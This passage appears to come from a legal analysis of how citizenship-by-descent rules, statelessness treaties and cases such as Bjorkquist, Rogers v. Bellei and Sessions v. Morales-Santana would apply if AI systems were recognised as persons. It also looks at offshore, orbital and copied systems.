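Canada's grant of citizenship to stateless children of citizens follows this list closely. *Registration as a British citizen* (2026), the Home Office's instructions to caseworkers, describes the British version. A stateless person born abroad to a British parent can register after three years in the United Kingdom or an overseas territory, with no more than 270 days away. This route would matter to Rafael's system if his mother had also been British by descent, because section 3(2) would then be unavailable.

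The Home Office asks for a birth certificate naming the parents and a letter from the country of birth confirming that the applicant has never been its citizen. Brazil could write such a letter about a computer program, but nobody could supply the birth certificate. If the British parent is the father, the Home Office also requires the parents' marriage certificate, and a man who built a system alone would not have one.

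The Convention on the Rights of the Child has many more member states than the 1961 Convention but is less specific. Article 7 requires states to register every child immediately after birth and gives the child a right to acquire a nationality. States must implement these rights in line with their own law and other treaty obligations, particularly where the child would otherwise be stateless. The article does not specify which state's nationality the child should get.

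The European Convention on Nationality comes closest to a general duty to allow citizenship by descent. Article 6 requires member states to give their nationality automatically to a citizen's child, but permits exceptions for children born abroad. Parental presence conditions and generational limits fall under those exceptions. Of the countries in the table, only Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark have ratified the convention.

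The same article lets states set their own procedure when a court order, recognition or a similar process establishes who the parent is. A developer would almost certainly need such a process to become a system's legal parent. Even a state that recognised the relationship could therefore require an application instead of granting citizenship automatically.

### Whether an AI system can be stateless

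AI systems are not stateless, even though no country considers any of them its national. The 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons defines a stateless person as a person whom no state considers its national under its law, so a program that is not a person cannot meet the definition. Legal personhood like a company's would not make an AI system stateless either, because it involves no birth or parents.

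Article 1 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child defines a child as a human being under 18, so an AI system could not rely on article 7 even in a country that recognised it as a natural person. The statelessness conventions and the European Convention on Nationality use the word "person", which leaves slightly more room for argument. But their drafters were plainly thinking of humans, and a court would probably read the word that way unless the member states agreed to extend it.

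Recognition by one country would not bind the others. Suppose Germany recognised Rafael's system as a person and Brazil did not. Brazil would have the first duty under the 1961 Convention because the system was built there, but it could argue that no person had been born. Article 4 would not require Germany to grant citizenship, since Brazil is a member of the treaty. The system would become a German citizen only because Germany's statute protects any child who would otherwise be stateless.

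If Rafael had finished the system in Texas, article 4 would apply, because the United States is not a party to the treaty. Germany would have a duty to give the system German nationality if the treaty's word "person" included AI systems. A German court might accept that reading for Germany's own obligations, even if other parties rejected it.

A recognised system could remain stateless in a country whose domestic law protected it less. It could then ask for the protections of the 1954 Convention. These include identity papers from the country where the stateless person is, so officials would first have to decide where the system was.

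The treaties would also limit a state's power to take citizenship away from a system later. The 1961 Convention generally forbids a state from withdrawing nationality if that would leave the person stateless. But it makes an exception for citizens born abroad, who may lose their nationality if, one year after reaching adulthood, they neither live in the country nor have registered with its authorities. A system built in 2026 would reach that point in 2045 if adulthood began at 18. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark could not use this exception, because the European Convention on Nationality allows a loss that causes statelessness only when the person obtained citizenship by fraud or concealment.

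## Challenging a limit in court

A developer who fails a residence test or a generational limit could ask a court to strike it down as unconstitutional. No court has heard such a claim for an AI system, but courts have decided three important cases about human families. In Canada, seven families won, and their children became citizens. In the United States, one man lost, and another proved discrimination but did not become a citizen.

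### The families in *Bjorkquist*

In December 2021, 23 people asked the Ontario Superior Court of Justice to strike down section 3(3)(a) of the Citizenship Act, which contained Canada's first-generation limit. According to the Attorney General of Canada's *Respondent's Factum* (2025), a later filing in the case, each family included Canadians who were born abroad, left Canada and had children in other countries. Under the limit, those children were not citizens. Alexander and Kane explain in their note on the case, *Statelessness, Gender, and Intersectionality in Bjorquist*, that at least one was born stateless.

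One of the parents, Emma Kenyon, was living in Hong Kong when she became pregnant. She and her husband were Canadians born abroad who had grown up and gone to school in Canada. According to a law firm's summary on Legal 500, the government advised her to return to Canada for the birth if she wanted her child to be a citizen. Returning would have put her finances and health at risk. Victoria Maruyama, who lived in Japan, would have had to give up her job and pay for her own health care in Canada.

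The families relied on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects individual rights. Justice Jasmine Akbarali ruled on 19 December 2023 that the limit violated the Charter rights to equality and mobility.

Section 15 of the Charter guarantees equality without discrimination on grounds such as national origin and sex. Akbarali held that "national origin" includes a person's country of birth, so the limit drew a distinction on a protected ground by treating citizens born abroad differently from citizens born in Canada. She then found that this distinction caused a disadvantage of the kind that section 15 forbids. Law Times' *Lost Canadians ruling 'a landmark case on sex discrimination,' says lawyer* reported her finding that citizens born abroad held "a lesser class of citizenship" because they had no automatic right to return to live in Canada with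 their children.

She also found that the limit affected women more, because only the pregnant parent could secure the child's citizenship by giving birth in Canada, and her partner could not take on the risks to her career or health. This made the discrimination "intersectional", arising from national origin and sex together. The Supreme Court of Canada has since recognised the importance of this kind of analysis in *Quebec v. Kanyinda*, according to the Asper Centre's constitutional law newsletter, *Outlook* (2026).

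Akbarali also considered expert evidence on the limit's history. The limit dated back to Canada's evacuation of citizens from Lebanon during the 2006 war, when some people used the phrase "Canadians of convenience". Alexander and Kane report that she found the limit perpetuated racist and patriarchal ideas long present in Canadian citizenship law.

Section 6 of the Charter gives every citizen the right to enter, remain in and leave Canada. The parents could move back to Canada, but their children could not automatically live there with them. Akbarali held that this interfered with the parents' own right to remain in Canada. She thought it was unrealistic to expect citizens abroad to fly home for every birth.

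### Why the government could not justify the limit

Under section 1 of the Charter, a government can justify restricting a right if it has an important aim and restricts the right no more than necessary. The government said the limit protected the value of Canadian citizenship and restricted how far citizenship could pass automatically. Legal 500 reports that Akbarali found these aims vague, symbolic and unsupported by evidence.

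She also held that the limit went too far, because it was a blanket ban that ignored a family's connection to Canada. The families had argued that the limit could treat siblings with the same ties differently because of where they were born, and that it did not apply to naturalised citizens. They pointed to more flexible rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

The government replied that the Charter contains no right to citizenship and that the families had other options. A parent could sponsor a child for permanent residence or ask the immigration minister to grant the child citizenship. Justice Akbarali rejected this argument because sponsorship was slow and the grant depended on the minister's discretion.

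### Whose rights the limit infringed

The successful claims mainly concerned the rights of citizen parents. Section 6 protects only citizens, and the equality claim compared citizens born abroad with citizens born in Canada.

The children made their own claim under section 7, which protects everyone's life, liberty and security of the person. They argued that the limit kept them from being raised by their parents in Canada. The government objected that some of them were foreigners living abroad, with no connection to Canada that would let them rely on the Charter. Akbarali let them proceed because they would have been citizens but for the limit they were challenging. Otherwise, the government could have used the limit to block their challenge to it.

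The children and their parents still lost on section 7, because Akbarali found that the limit did not separate families or prevent parents from raising their children. She exempted several applicants from the limit, which made the children citizens. She ordered the government to issue citizenship certificates to some of the children within 14 working days of receiving their applications, but awarded no damages.

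Alexander and Kane criticise the court for not dealing directly with statelessness. The families had not argued that statelessness in itself violates the Charter, and two other Canadian cases raised that question without settling it. In *Budlakoti* (2015), the court found that the applicant had other ways to get citizenship, and in *Bakhtiari* (2023), it found that the applicant was not stateless.

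### A ruling that never took effect

In January 2024 the immigration minister, Marc Miller, announced that the government would not appeal. He said in Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Canada will not appeal decision that strikes down first generation limit* (2024) that the limit had "unacceptable consequences" for Canadians whose children were born abroad. Without an appeal, no higher court has reviewed Akbarali's reasoning, and judges in other provinces do not have to follow it.

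Akbarali had declared the limit invalid but suspended the declaration for six months so that Parliament could replace the limit. The court then extended the suspension repeatedly.

| Date of order | Suspended until | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2023 | 19 June 2024 | Time for Parliament to act |
| 19 June 2024 | 9 August 2024 | The government had asked for six more months |
| August 2024 | 19 December 2024 | The government had set up grants for urgent cases |
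| 13 December 2024 | 19 March 2025 | Parliament had not passed the first bill |
| 13 March 2025 | 25 April 2025 | The bill had died; the government had asked for a year |
| 11 April 2025 | 20 November 2025 | Parliament had lost time to a suspended session and an election |
| By 17 November 2025 | January 2026 | Parliament was close to passing Bill C-3 |

For each extension, the government had to show extraordinary circumstances. The court considered, among other things, how likely Parliament was to pass a new law and whether further delay would undermine confidence in the justice system. The Government of Canada's *Ontario Superior Court of Justice's Decision on First Generation Limit* (2024) warned that without a new law, many families could pass on citizenship indefinitely, while children adopted abroad would still face the limit.

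The grants for urgent cases helped only some families. By early February 2025 the department had received 1,170 applications from people affected by the limit and accepted 355 for urgent consideration. It had granted citizenship to 82 people and refused no one, according to the Attorney General of Canada.

Parliament's replacement law came into force in December 2025, a month before the last deadline, so the court's declaration never took effect. The applicants with exemptions did not have to wait for the new law, but other families waited almost two years. A developer who won a similar case would therefore want a personal exemption too.

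### *Rogers v. Bellei*

In 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a rule that took citizenship away from people who already had it. The case concerned Aldo Mario Bellei, who was born in Italy in 1939 to an Italian father and a mother from Philadelphia. His mother had spent enough time in the United States to make him an American citizen from birth. To keep his citizenship, he had to live in the United States for five continuous years between the ages of 14 and 28, which meant moving there before he turned 23.

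Bellei visited the United States five times but never lived there. He registered for the American draft and passed an army medical examination. Officials warned him about the rule twice in 1963 and told him in 1964 that he had lost his citizenship.

In *Bellei v. Rusk* (1969), three judges of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in his favour, relying on two recent Supreme Court decisions. In *Schneider v. Rusk*, the Court had protected naturalised citizens who returned to live in their native countries, saying that living abroad "is no badge of lack of allegiance". In *Afroyim v. Rusk*, it had held that Congress could not take away a person's citizenship without their consent.

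The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling by five votes to four. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, relied on the first sentence of the Fourteenth Amendment, which gives citizenship to all persons "born or naturalized in the United States". Schneider and Afroyim had both naturalised there. Bellei had become a citizen at birth in Italy, so his citizenship came only from a statute, and the amendment did not protect it.

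Bellei's lawyer had conceded that Congress could have refused him citizenship or required a period of residence first. Blackmun saw no good reason why Congress could impose a residence condition before granting citizenship but not afterwards. If the Court barred the later condition, he expected Congress to stop granting citizenship at birth to children like Bellei. He also thought Congress had reason to worry about dual nationality, and noted that Bellei would not be stateless, because he was still Italian.

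Justice Hugo Black, joined by William Douglas and Thurgood Marshall, objected that the Constitution does not protect some citizens less than others. He considered anyone who gained citizenship through an act of Congress to be naturalised, and read "in the United States" to include being naturalised *into* the country. He argued that if Congress let embassy officials naturalise people abroad, those people would surely have full protection. He also complained that the majority had replaced the Constitution's text with its own view of fairness. Justice William Brennan dissented separately, joined by Douglas.

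A developer who failed the American five-year test would have an even weaker case than Bellei did. The test applies before the child becomes a citizen, and Bellei's lawyer accepted that Congress could impose that kind of condition. Congress has imposed such conditions since 1790, when it denied citizenship to children born abroad whose fathers had never lived in the United States.

Under *Bellei*, the place where a developer finishes a system could also affect its citizenship long afterwards. If courts accepted a system finished in Texas as a person born in the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment would protect its citizenship, while a system finished in Norway could be a citizen only under a statute. Congress no longer requires such citizens to move to the United States to keep their citizenship, but *Bellei* would allow it to restore that requirement.

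### *Sessions v. Morales-Santana*

Luis Morales-Santana moved to Puerto Rico at 13 and lived in the United States for most of his life. In 2000, after he was convicted of several crimes in New York, the government tried to deport him. He argued that he had been a citizen since birth through his American father, who had missed the presence requirement by 20 days. An unmarried American mother would have needed only one year in the country.

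The law treated sons and daughters alike, so Morales-Santana had not suffered sex discrimination himself. Ginsburg let him rely on his father's right to equal treatment because they were closely related and his father had died in 1976, too early to bring the claim.

*Sessions v. Morales-Santana: Beyond the Mean Remedy* (2018), by the legal scholar John Vlahoplus, explains that older cases treated Congress's decisions about citizenship much like political questions, which courts rarely review. Ginsburg applied a stricter standard because the law treated mothers and fathers differently and because Morales-Santana said he was already a citizen, rather than asking to be let in as a foreigner. The government therefore needed an "exceedingly persuasive" reason for the distinction between mothers and fathers.

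The government argued that the different periods ensured a connection between the child and the United States. Ginsburg pointed out that a mother with one year in the country could pass citizenship to a child who never went there, while a father a few days short of the period required of him could not, even if he raised the child in the United States.

The government also said the shorter period for mothers reduced statelessness. Ginsburg found little sign that Congress had considered this. Experts told the Court that as many as 45 countries had not let an unmarried mother pass on her nationality to a child born abroad to a foreign father. So the children of unmarried American fathers had also been at risk of statelessness, perhaps more than those of unmarried American mothers.

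To end the discrimination, the Court could give unmarried fathers the shorter period or give unmarried mothers the longer one. Courts usually extend a benefit to the people wrongly denied it. But here the longer period was the general rule, which also covered married couples, and the shorter one was an exception. If unmarried fathers got the exception, married parents would face a stricter test than unmarried ones. Ginsburg thought Congress would have preferred to end the exception, and cited *Bellei* on the importance Congress attached to residence. *Morales-Santana and the Mean Remedy*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, criticised the decision for leaving the children of unmarried mothers worse off without helping Morales-Santana.

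The two countries' equality cases ended differently partly because of how their laws were written. Section 3(3)(a) of the Canadian Act excluded some children from a general rule that made people citizens, so exempting them from that section was enough to give them citizenship. In the American case, the unconstitutional provision was a benefit for mothers, and striking it down left only the longer requirement. A developer should therefore check what law would remain if it won. If a court struck down the whole of paragraph (g), which contains the five-year test, the system would have no rule under which to claim citizenship.

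### What a developer could argue

If Canada had recognised developers as parents while the first-generation limit was still in force, Léa, the Canadian developer born in Geneva, could have brought the same claims as the *Bjorkquist* families. However, she would have suffered only some of the same harms.

| Harm in *Bjorkquist* | Does it apply to a developer? |
|---|---|
| A citizen born abroad cannot pass on citizenship as one born in Canada can | Yes |
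| A pregnant woman has to travel to Canada to give birth | No |
| Women face risks that their partners cannot share | No |
| A parent cannot automatically live in Canada with a dependent child | Only if Canada restricted the entry of AI systems |
| The child may be stateless | Yes, but the ruling did not depend on this |

Léa would have a good basis for claiming unequal treatment, because the limit distinguishes between citizens by their own country of birth, whatever kind of child they have. But she would have more trouble proving a serious disadvantage. Kenyon had to choose between her son's citizenship and her own health and finances, whereas Léa might be able to avoid the limit by working remotely from Geneva to finish the system on a computer in Quebec. A male developer in her position would face the same limit and have the same option, so she could not show that it affected women more.

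Her mobility claim would be even weaker. She could fly to Montreal and use the system from there while it kept running in Geneva, whereas a parent in Montreal could not care for a baby left in Geneva.

Recognising the system as a person could change this. Canada might then require foreign AI systems to have permission to live or work there, and Léa might have to leave hers behind when she moved home. Alexander and Kane report that the court included both professional and family needs among the reasons citizens need to move freely. If Léa's work depended on the system, she could argue that the restriction made it harder for her to live in Canada. She would still have to show that the system depended on her as a child does on a parent, which would be difficult if another engineer could maintain it.

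An American developer could not make Léa's main argument, because the five-year test applies to citizen parents regardless of where they were born. She could object that two citizen parents need much less time in the country. But a court would probably ask only whether Congress had a reasonable basis for treating couples with only one citizen differently, and *Bellei* suggests that the court would find one.

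The government could also cite *Tuan Anh Nguyen v. INS* (2001), in which the Supreme Court let Congress require unmarried fathers to acknowledge paternity formally, because a mother proves her biological link to the child by giving birth. The decision would help the government defend biological requirements, which no developer could meet.

### What the system could argue for itself

An AI system could claim constitutional rights only if the law already recognised it as a person. Section 6 of the Charter covers "every citizen", section 7 "everyone" and section 15 "every individual". A court would not interpret any of these terms to include a program simply because its developer had failed a residence test.

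The *Bjorkquist* children could rely on the Charter because only the limit kept them from citizenship. That argument would not work for an unrecognised AI system, because even without the limit, a court would still have to accept that the system was a person, that it had been born, and that its developer was its parent.

If Canada had already accepted all of that, the system would be in much the same position as the children. A court might let it sue, but it could not rely on section 6 unless it were a citizen, and the children's section 7 claim failed. It could try an equality claim based on statelessness, although no Canadian court has accepted one. Its best chance would probably be for its developer to win and for the court to exempt the system from the limit, as Akbarali did for the children.

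American law might let the system rely on its developer's rights, as Morales-Santana relied on his father's. That would help mainly if the developer had died or otherwise could not sue, since a living developer could bring the claim herself.

### The government's reply

Government lawyers would probably argue first that nobody has a right to pass citizenship to an AI system, so a legislature that chose to allow this could attach conditions, as Blackmun said of Congress. This argument might succeed in the United States, but the Canadian government made a similar one in *Bjorkquist* and lost.

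They could also point to the risk of mass copying, which is more concrete than the "value of citizenship" and which the government could support with evidence. But a first-generation limit would do little to reduce that risk, because the limit would not apply to developers born in Canada. A court would probably tell the government to limit the number of copies for every developer instead.

The government's best reply is that Léa has lost very little. The *Bjorkquist* families proved that the limit affected their health, their work and their ability to move home with their children. Léa can live in Canada, keep her job and use her system wherever she goes. She might still object to belonging to "a lesser class of citizenship", but without the practical harms her case would be much weaker than Kenyon's. Her case would improve if Canada barred foreign AI systems from entering or working in the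 country, because she would then lose the use of her system by moving home.

### Whether the 1,095-day test would survive

The new test accounts for a parent's connection to Canada, which addresses Akbarali's main criticism of the old limit. Kenyon, who grew up and went to school in Canada, would almost certainly pass. The immigration minister, Lena Metlege Diab, defended counting scattered days by telling senators that some people build their connection to Canada in stages. She gave the example of a child who spends every summer with grandparents in Nova Scotia (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025).

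The test also has support outside the government. Kachulis and Perez-Leclerc report that a Senate committee heard broad support for it in 2024. The Canadian Bar Association backed citizenship beyond the first generation for families with a substantial connection to Canada. One supporter in the Senate noted that immigrants must meet a similar requirement to naturalise.

But the test still distinguishes between citizens by where they were born, and it can affect pregnant women differently. Suppose a woman and a man, both Canadians born abroad, are each expecting a child with a foreign partner, and each is 60 days short of the requirement. The man can spend 60 days in Canada while his partner stays at home, but the woman has to travel while pregnant. This burden is lighter than the old limit's, because a woman can make up the days before she becomes pregnant.

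The first serious challenge may come from people adopted abroad. Senator David Arnot told the minister that the test discriminates against children adopted from other countries by Canadians living in Canada. A child born in Zambia and raised in Toronto by adoptive parents must prove 1,095 days in Canada to pass on citizenship to a child born abroad, while an adopted child born in Toronto need not. Arnot said this breached the Charter and international adoption law. He said Sujit Choudhry, a lawyer for the *Bjorkquist* families, agreed. Arnot also said that about 4,000 people were affected and warned that a case could take five to ten years to reach the Supreme Court of Canada. Alain Laurencelle, a government lawyer, said at the same hearing that the Department of Justice had found no Charter problem with the bill.

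A court would probably uphold the test for most families, because it measures a parent's connection to Canada and gives parents years to build one. People adopted abroad may have a better case, although for those who grew up in Canada, the main burden is proving they lived there. Léa's case would be weaker, because she could pass by spending one summer in Canada and would struggle to show how the delay had harmed her.

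Winning might not help Léa. Parliament could end the unequal treatment by requiring 1,095 days in Canada from every Canadian whose child is born abroad, much as the American court applied the longer period to mothers too. Léa would still not meet the requirement, and neither would a developer who was born in Winnipeg and left as a baby.

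## Whether the limits would stop systems built offshore

This section assumes that the law accepts an AI system as a person and its developer, even one working alone, as its parent. An American or Canadian developer who already qualifies to pass on citizenship can still do so after moving a project offshore, because the limits depend on the developer's past, such as place of birth or days spent in the country. The location of the computers matters only for deciding whether the system was born abroad.

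### Developers who leave and developers who never lived there

Martin, the American developer in Berlin, had spent about 5,480 days in the United States before he settled in Germany. Those days do not expire, so he could pass citizenship to the system he finished at 29 and to another he finished at 70, even if he never went back.

Neither country limits how many children one parent can have. At OpenAI, more than two thirds of researchers average daily peaks of at least four AI agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If each running copy were a separate person, an American who worked that way from Berlin could add several citizens in an ordinary working day.

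A whole laboratory could leave too. Suppose 200 engineers who grew up in California move to Singapore with their employer in 2027. For the rest of their careers, every system they finished there would qualify through them. The five-year test would begin to have an effect only when engineers raised in Singapore took over, perhaps 25 years later. Canada's test would take just as long to affect a laboratory of engineers born in Canada.

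The limits do stop developers raised abroad from passing citizenship to their systems, whatever they build. Anita, with 672 days in the United States, and Léa, with 972 in Canada, both fail the residence requirements. If Anita designed a system for hospitals in Ohio and an American company paid for it, the system would not be a citizen, even though one Martin built to answer letters in German for a Berlin savings bank would be.

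### A parent chosen for the days

Anita's laboratory could try to get around her problem by naming someone else as the parent. Suppose its London office employs Greg, an accountant who grew up in Denver and lived there until he was 22, so he passes the five-year test. The laboratory could also name Anita and Greg together, because when both parents are citizens, only one of them needs to have resided in the United States. A Canadian company would need only an employee who was born in Canada.

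Officials already deal with similar arrangements in human families. A 2017 German law required notaries and registrars to suspend an acknowledgment of paternity if they suspected its only purpose was to secure citizenship or a right to stay. The warning signs included payment, the lack of any personal relationship with the mother or child, and earlier acknowledgments of children by several foreign mothers. The law exempted biological fathers. Greg would show all three signs if the laboratory paid him to be the parent of every system it built, and he could not qualify for the exemption.

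A state could instead demand evidence that the named parent had a real role:

- dated training records and code showing what the person did before the system was finished
- authority to start, change or stop the training
- an official record from the time of creation that names the person as the parent
- a binding promise to answer for the system and pay for its upkeep, even after leaving the company.

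The first two would rule out Greg. The promise would be harder for everyone. Unlike a parent, an employee can resign, and the employer usually keeps the weights. Anita might design a system, oversee its training for a year and lose all access to it when she changed jobs. If the state accepted only people who kept some control over the system, it would exclude most employees as well as the accountants, leaving mainly founders and people who build systems at home.

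Requiring evidence that the named parent had a real role in building the system would also do little when many people had one. If 300 engineers worked on a system and one of them grew up in Ohio, the company could truthfully name that engineer as the parent. An official might suspect that the company chose her because of where she grew up, but could hardly call her parenthood a sham.

### Working at home on foreign servers

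A developer who has always lived in Seattle might train a system on rented computers in Norway because electricity is cheaper there. If the law treats the location of the computers as the place of birth, the system was born abroad but is a citizen by descent, because she easily meets the residence requirement. If the law treats her desk as the place of birth, the system was born in the United States and is a citizen without the descent rule.

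The choice matters much more for people who cannot pass on American citizenship by descent. Suppose Chidi, a Nigerian engineer, works in the same Seattle office on a temporary visa. If citizenship depends on where the computers are, his system is a citizen if he trains it in Texas but a foreigner if he trains it in Norway. If it depends on where he works, the system is a citizen in both cases.

For Anita in London, the results are reversed. If birthplace depends on where the computers are, she can rent some in Virginia, as Léa could in Quebec, and the system qualifies by birthplace. If it depends on where she works, she can fly to New York for the day training ends. A developer who knew the rule could therefore avoid the five-year test by paying for a server or a plane ticket.

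### Ships, aircraft and satellites

A developer could also finish a system outside every country's territory. Canada counts births on its ships and aircraft as births in Canada, so if Léa boarded a Canadian airline's flight from Geneva to Montreal and finished training a small system on her laptop over the Atlantic, the system would be a citizen by birthplace.

Britain is more selective and treats a birth on a British-registered ship or aircraft as a birth in the United Kingdom only if a parent is a British citizen or the child would otherwise be stateless. Rafael, the British citizen by descent in São Paulo, meets the first condition. A system he finished on such a ship would be a British citizen, but not "by descent", so it would not share Rafael's limits on passing on citizenship.

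American law does not count birth on an American ship on the high seas as birth in the United States. A federal appeals court held this in *Lam Mow v. Nagle* (1928), which concerned a man born to Chinese parents on a merchant ship. Anita would therefore still have to meet the five-year requirement.

Under article 3 of the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness, a birth on a ship counts as a birth in the state whose flag the ship flies, and a birth on an aircraft as one in the state of registration. This rule applies only to determining which member state owes a duty to a stateless person. If Rafael finished his system on a ship flying Panama's flag, Panama would have the first duty, provided it accepted the system as a person.

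Data centres at sea have raised few of these questions so far because the best-known ones have been close to land, and coastal states have sovereignty over the sea up to 12 nautical miles from shore. Microsoft kept a sealed container of servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company later placed servers off Hainan. No large AI developer is known to train systems on the high seas.

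Computing in orbit has begun, but on a tiny scale. On 1 October 2026, Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite carrying four of its AI chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). The chips can run for only 15 minutes before they must cool down. But SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and Blue Origin 51,600. SpaceX's orbital computing may arrive by 2027, according to Griessel (2026) in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*. The Los Angeles start-up Orbital is preparing its first test for the same year (Tarre, 2026, *Orbital raises USD $5 million for AI compute satellites*).

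Four chips would take too long to train a leading model. But if the law treats the end of training as the birth, a developer could do nearly all the training on the ground and run only the last few minutes in orbit.

No state can own any part of outer space. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it, but registration does not make the satellite national territory. Canada's birthplace rule covers ships, aircraft and hovercraft, but not spacecraft. Article 3 of the 1961 Convention does not cover spacecraft either.

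For patent purposes, Congress generally treats an invention made on an American space object as made in the United States, but it has passed no such rule for births. If a training run on Google's satellite produced both a new cooling method and a new AI system, the method would count as made in the United States, but the system would have been born abroad and would need a parent who had spent enough days in the United States.

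*Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center* (Amir, 2026) describes a consortium anchored in France, with financing from the United Arab Emirates, that plans 50 satellites carrying AI. A 1975 convention requires states that launch an object together to agree on which one will register it. If a nationality law relied on registration, a system's birthplace would depend on that agreement.

Finishing a system in orbit could even help Rafael. If Brazil began to recognise AI systems, a system he finished in São Paulo would be Brazilian, so the German and Italian exceptions for stateless children would not cover it. A system finished in orbit would be Brazilian only if he registered it with the Brazilian authorities or it later moved to Brazil and opted for citizenship. It might therefore be German or Italian from birth, though an official could object that Rafael had left it stateless on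 purpose.

### AI systems as parents

If AI systems could be citizens, one that built another might claim to be its parent. No AI system is known to have built a successor without human help, but agents do a growing share of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks unaided. In October they finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI notes that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

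Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas that the company sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, its coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

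At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means it completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. On these figures, a human still has the better claim to be the parent because people set the goals and approve the results, but that claim will weaken if Claude's share keeps rising.

Paragraph (g) in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2023) requires at least two of the five years to come after the parent's 14th birthday, so no parent can meet it before turning 16. An AI system finished in December 2026 could not qualify as a parent until December 2042.

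Canada sets no minimum age for passing on citizenship. A system built in Toronto would count as born in Canada, so it could pass on citizenship to a system it built in Zurich a week later. A system built abroad that was a citizen by descent would first need to spend 1,095 days, or about three years, in Canada.

Developers withdraw most models sooner than that. The table uses the dates in the models' names and the retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI confirmed the date for GPT-5 in a later list. The names of the two GPT-4 versions omit the year, 2023.

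| Model | Date of version | Retirement date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 491 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 676 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 774 |
| GPT-4o, first version | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 893 |
| GPT-4, March version | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 1,108 |
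| GPT-4, June version | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,228 |

None of these models lasted close to 16 years. Only the two GPT-4 versions lasted at least 1,095 days, and the first would have had to spend all but 13 days of its existence in Canada to meet the Canadian test.

For AI families, Canada's present test would therefore work much like the first-generation limit that Parliament repealed. The Toronto system could pass citizenship to the one in Zurich, but the Zurich system would probably be retired before it had spent enough days in Canada to pass citizenship to a third system, also built abroad.

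The American wait does not apply to two citizen parents, because paragraph (c) sets no minimum age or length of stay for them. Two citizen systems, each a month old, might qualify to pass on citizenship if one of them had already had a residence in the United States, whereas either of them with a foreign co-parent would have to wait 16 years. The two systems would still have to persuade an official that a server can be a principal home. A citizen system with Martin as co-parent would not, because his childhood home in Ohio would meet the residence requirement for both of them.

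A model can also outlast its retirement. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under that policy, which includes an interview with the model about being retired. OpenAI sometimes lets customers pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. If stored weights count as a living person, Opus 3 would turn 16 in 2040, after 14 years in storage.

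If retirement counted as death instead, existing Canadian law would cover a system that finished training after its parent had retired. A child born after a parent's death is treated as born before it, and the Parliament of Canada extended that rule to the new test in 2025. The system could therefore still rely on its parent's citizenship, provided that the parent had spent enough days in Canada.

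### Where software is present

Day counts work for humans because a person can be in only one country at a time, but one AI system may answer questions from servers in Virginia, Dublin and Montreal in the same second. A state could count the places where the system's weights are stored, where it runs, or where people use it. By the last measure, a popular system could be present in almost every country every day.

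Because Canada counts part of a day as a whole day, a system that handled one request a day on a Montreal server could reach 1,095 days in three years while doing nearly all its work elsewhere. Someone might also argue that 1,095 copies running in Canada for one afternoon had together spent 1,095 days there. A court would almost certainly reject that, because two Canadian parents cannot combine their days. If each copy is a separate person, each would need its own 1,095 days.

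The system might have little control over its own presence. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models on its Bedrock service, and Google does the same on the version of Google Cloud that it manages. According to Anthropic, a model's status can differ between platforms as a result. A system that had been retired from Anthropic's own service in Virginia could keep accumulating days of presence on Amazon's computers in Oregon until Amazon switched it off. Employers sometimes decide where human parents are posted, but those parents can resign and go home.

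### Copies and updates as generations

Suppose a developer born in Winnipeg finishes a system in Zurich. It is a Canadian citizen by descent. It then copies itself to a server in Geneva. The result depends on how the law describes the copy:

- If the copy is the same person as the original, it is already a citizen.
- If it is another child of the developer, it is a citizen by descent, like the original.
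- If it is the original's child, it is not a citizen, because the original has not spent 1,095 days in Canada.

A court might look at who started the copying. That would be easy to decide if the developer typed the command herself, but harder if she told the system to finish a job by Friday and it launched 40 copies to meet the deadline.

Updates raise the same problem more slowly. The dated versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are 98 days apart. If each version counted as the child of the one before, a family of AI systems could reach a first-generation limit in a few months, whereas a human family usually takes decades.

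If an update leaves the system the same person, its days of residence carry over. A company could then keep one legal person going for 16 years by calling every new release an update, even after replacing all the original weights. It would have good reason to do this, since a new system would start from zero. When OpenAI retires a model, it also retires the fine-tuned versions that customers made by training that model further. This fits the idea that further training produces a variant and not a child, but OpenAI adopted the practice to manage its products, and no court would have to follow it.

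### Cases and results

In the table, the place of birth is the location of the computers unless otherwise noted. "Enough days" means enough to meet the American five-year test, assuming a lone parent can use it, or the Canadian 1,095-day test.

| Case | American rule | Canadian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen with enough days moves abroad and builds there | Passes, for any number of systems | Passes, for any number of systems |
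| Citizen born and raised abroad, without enough days, builds abroad | Fails | Fails |
| Company abroad names a qualifying employee | Passes if officials accept the employee as the parent | Same |
| Citizen born and raised at home uses foreign servers | Passes by descent | Passes by descent, without a count |
| Foreigner living in the country uses foreign servers | Fails, unless the developer's desk is the place of birth | Same |
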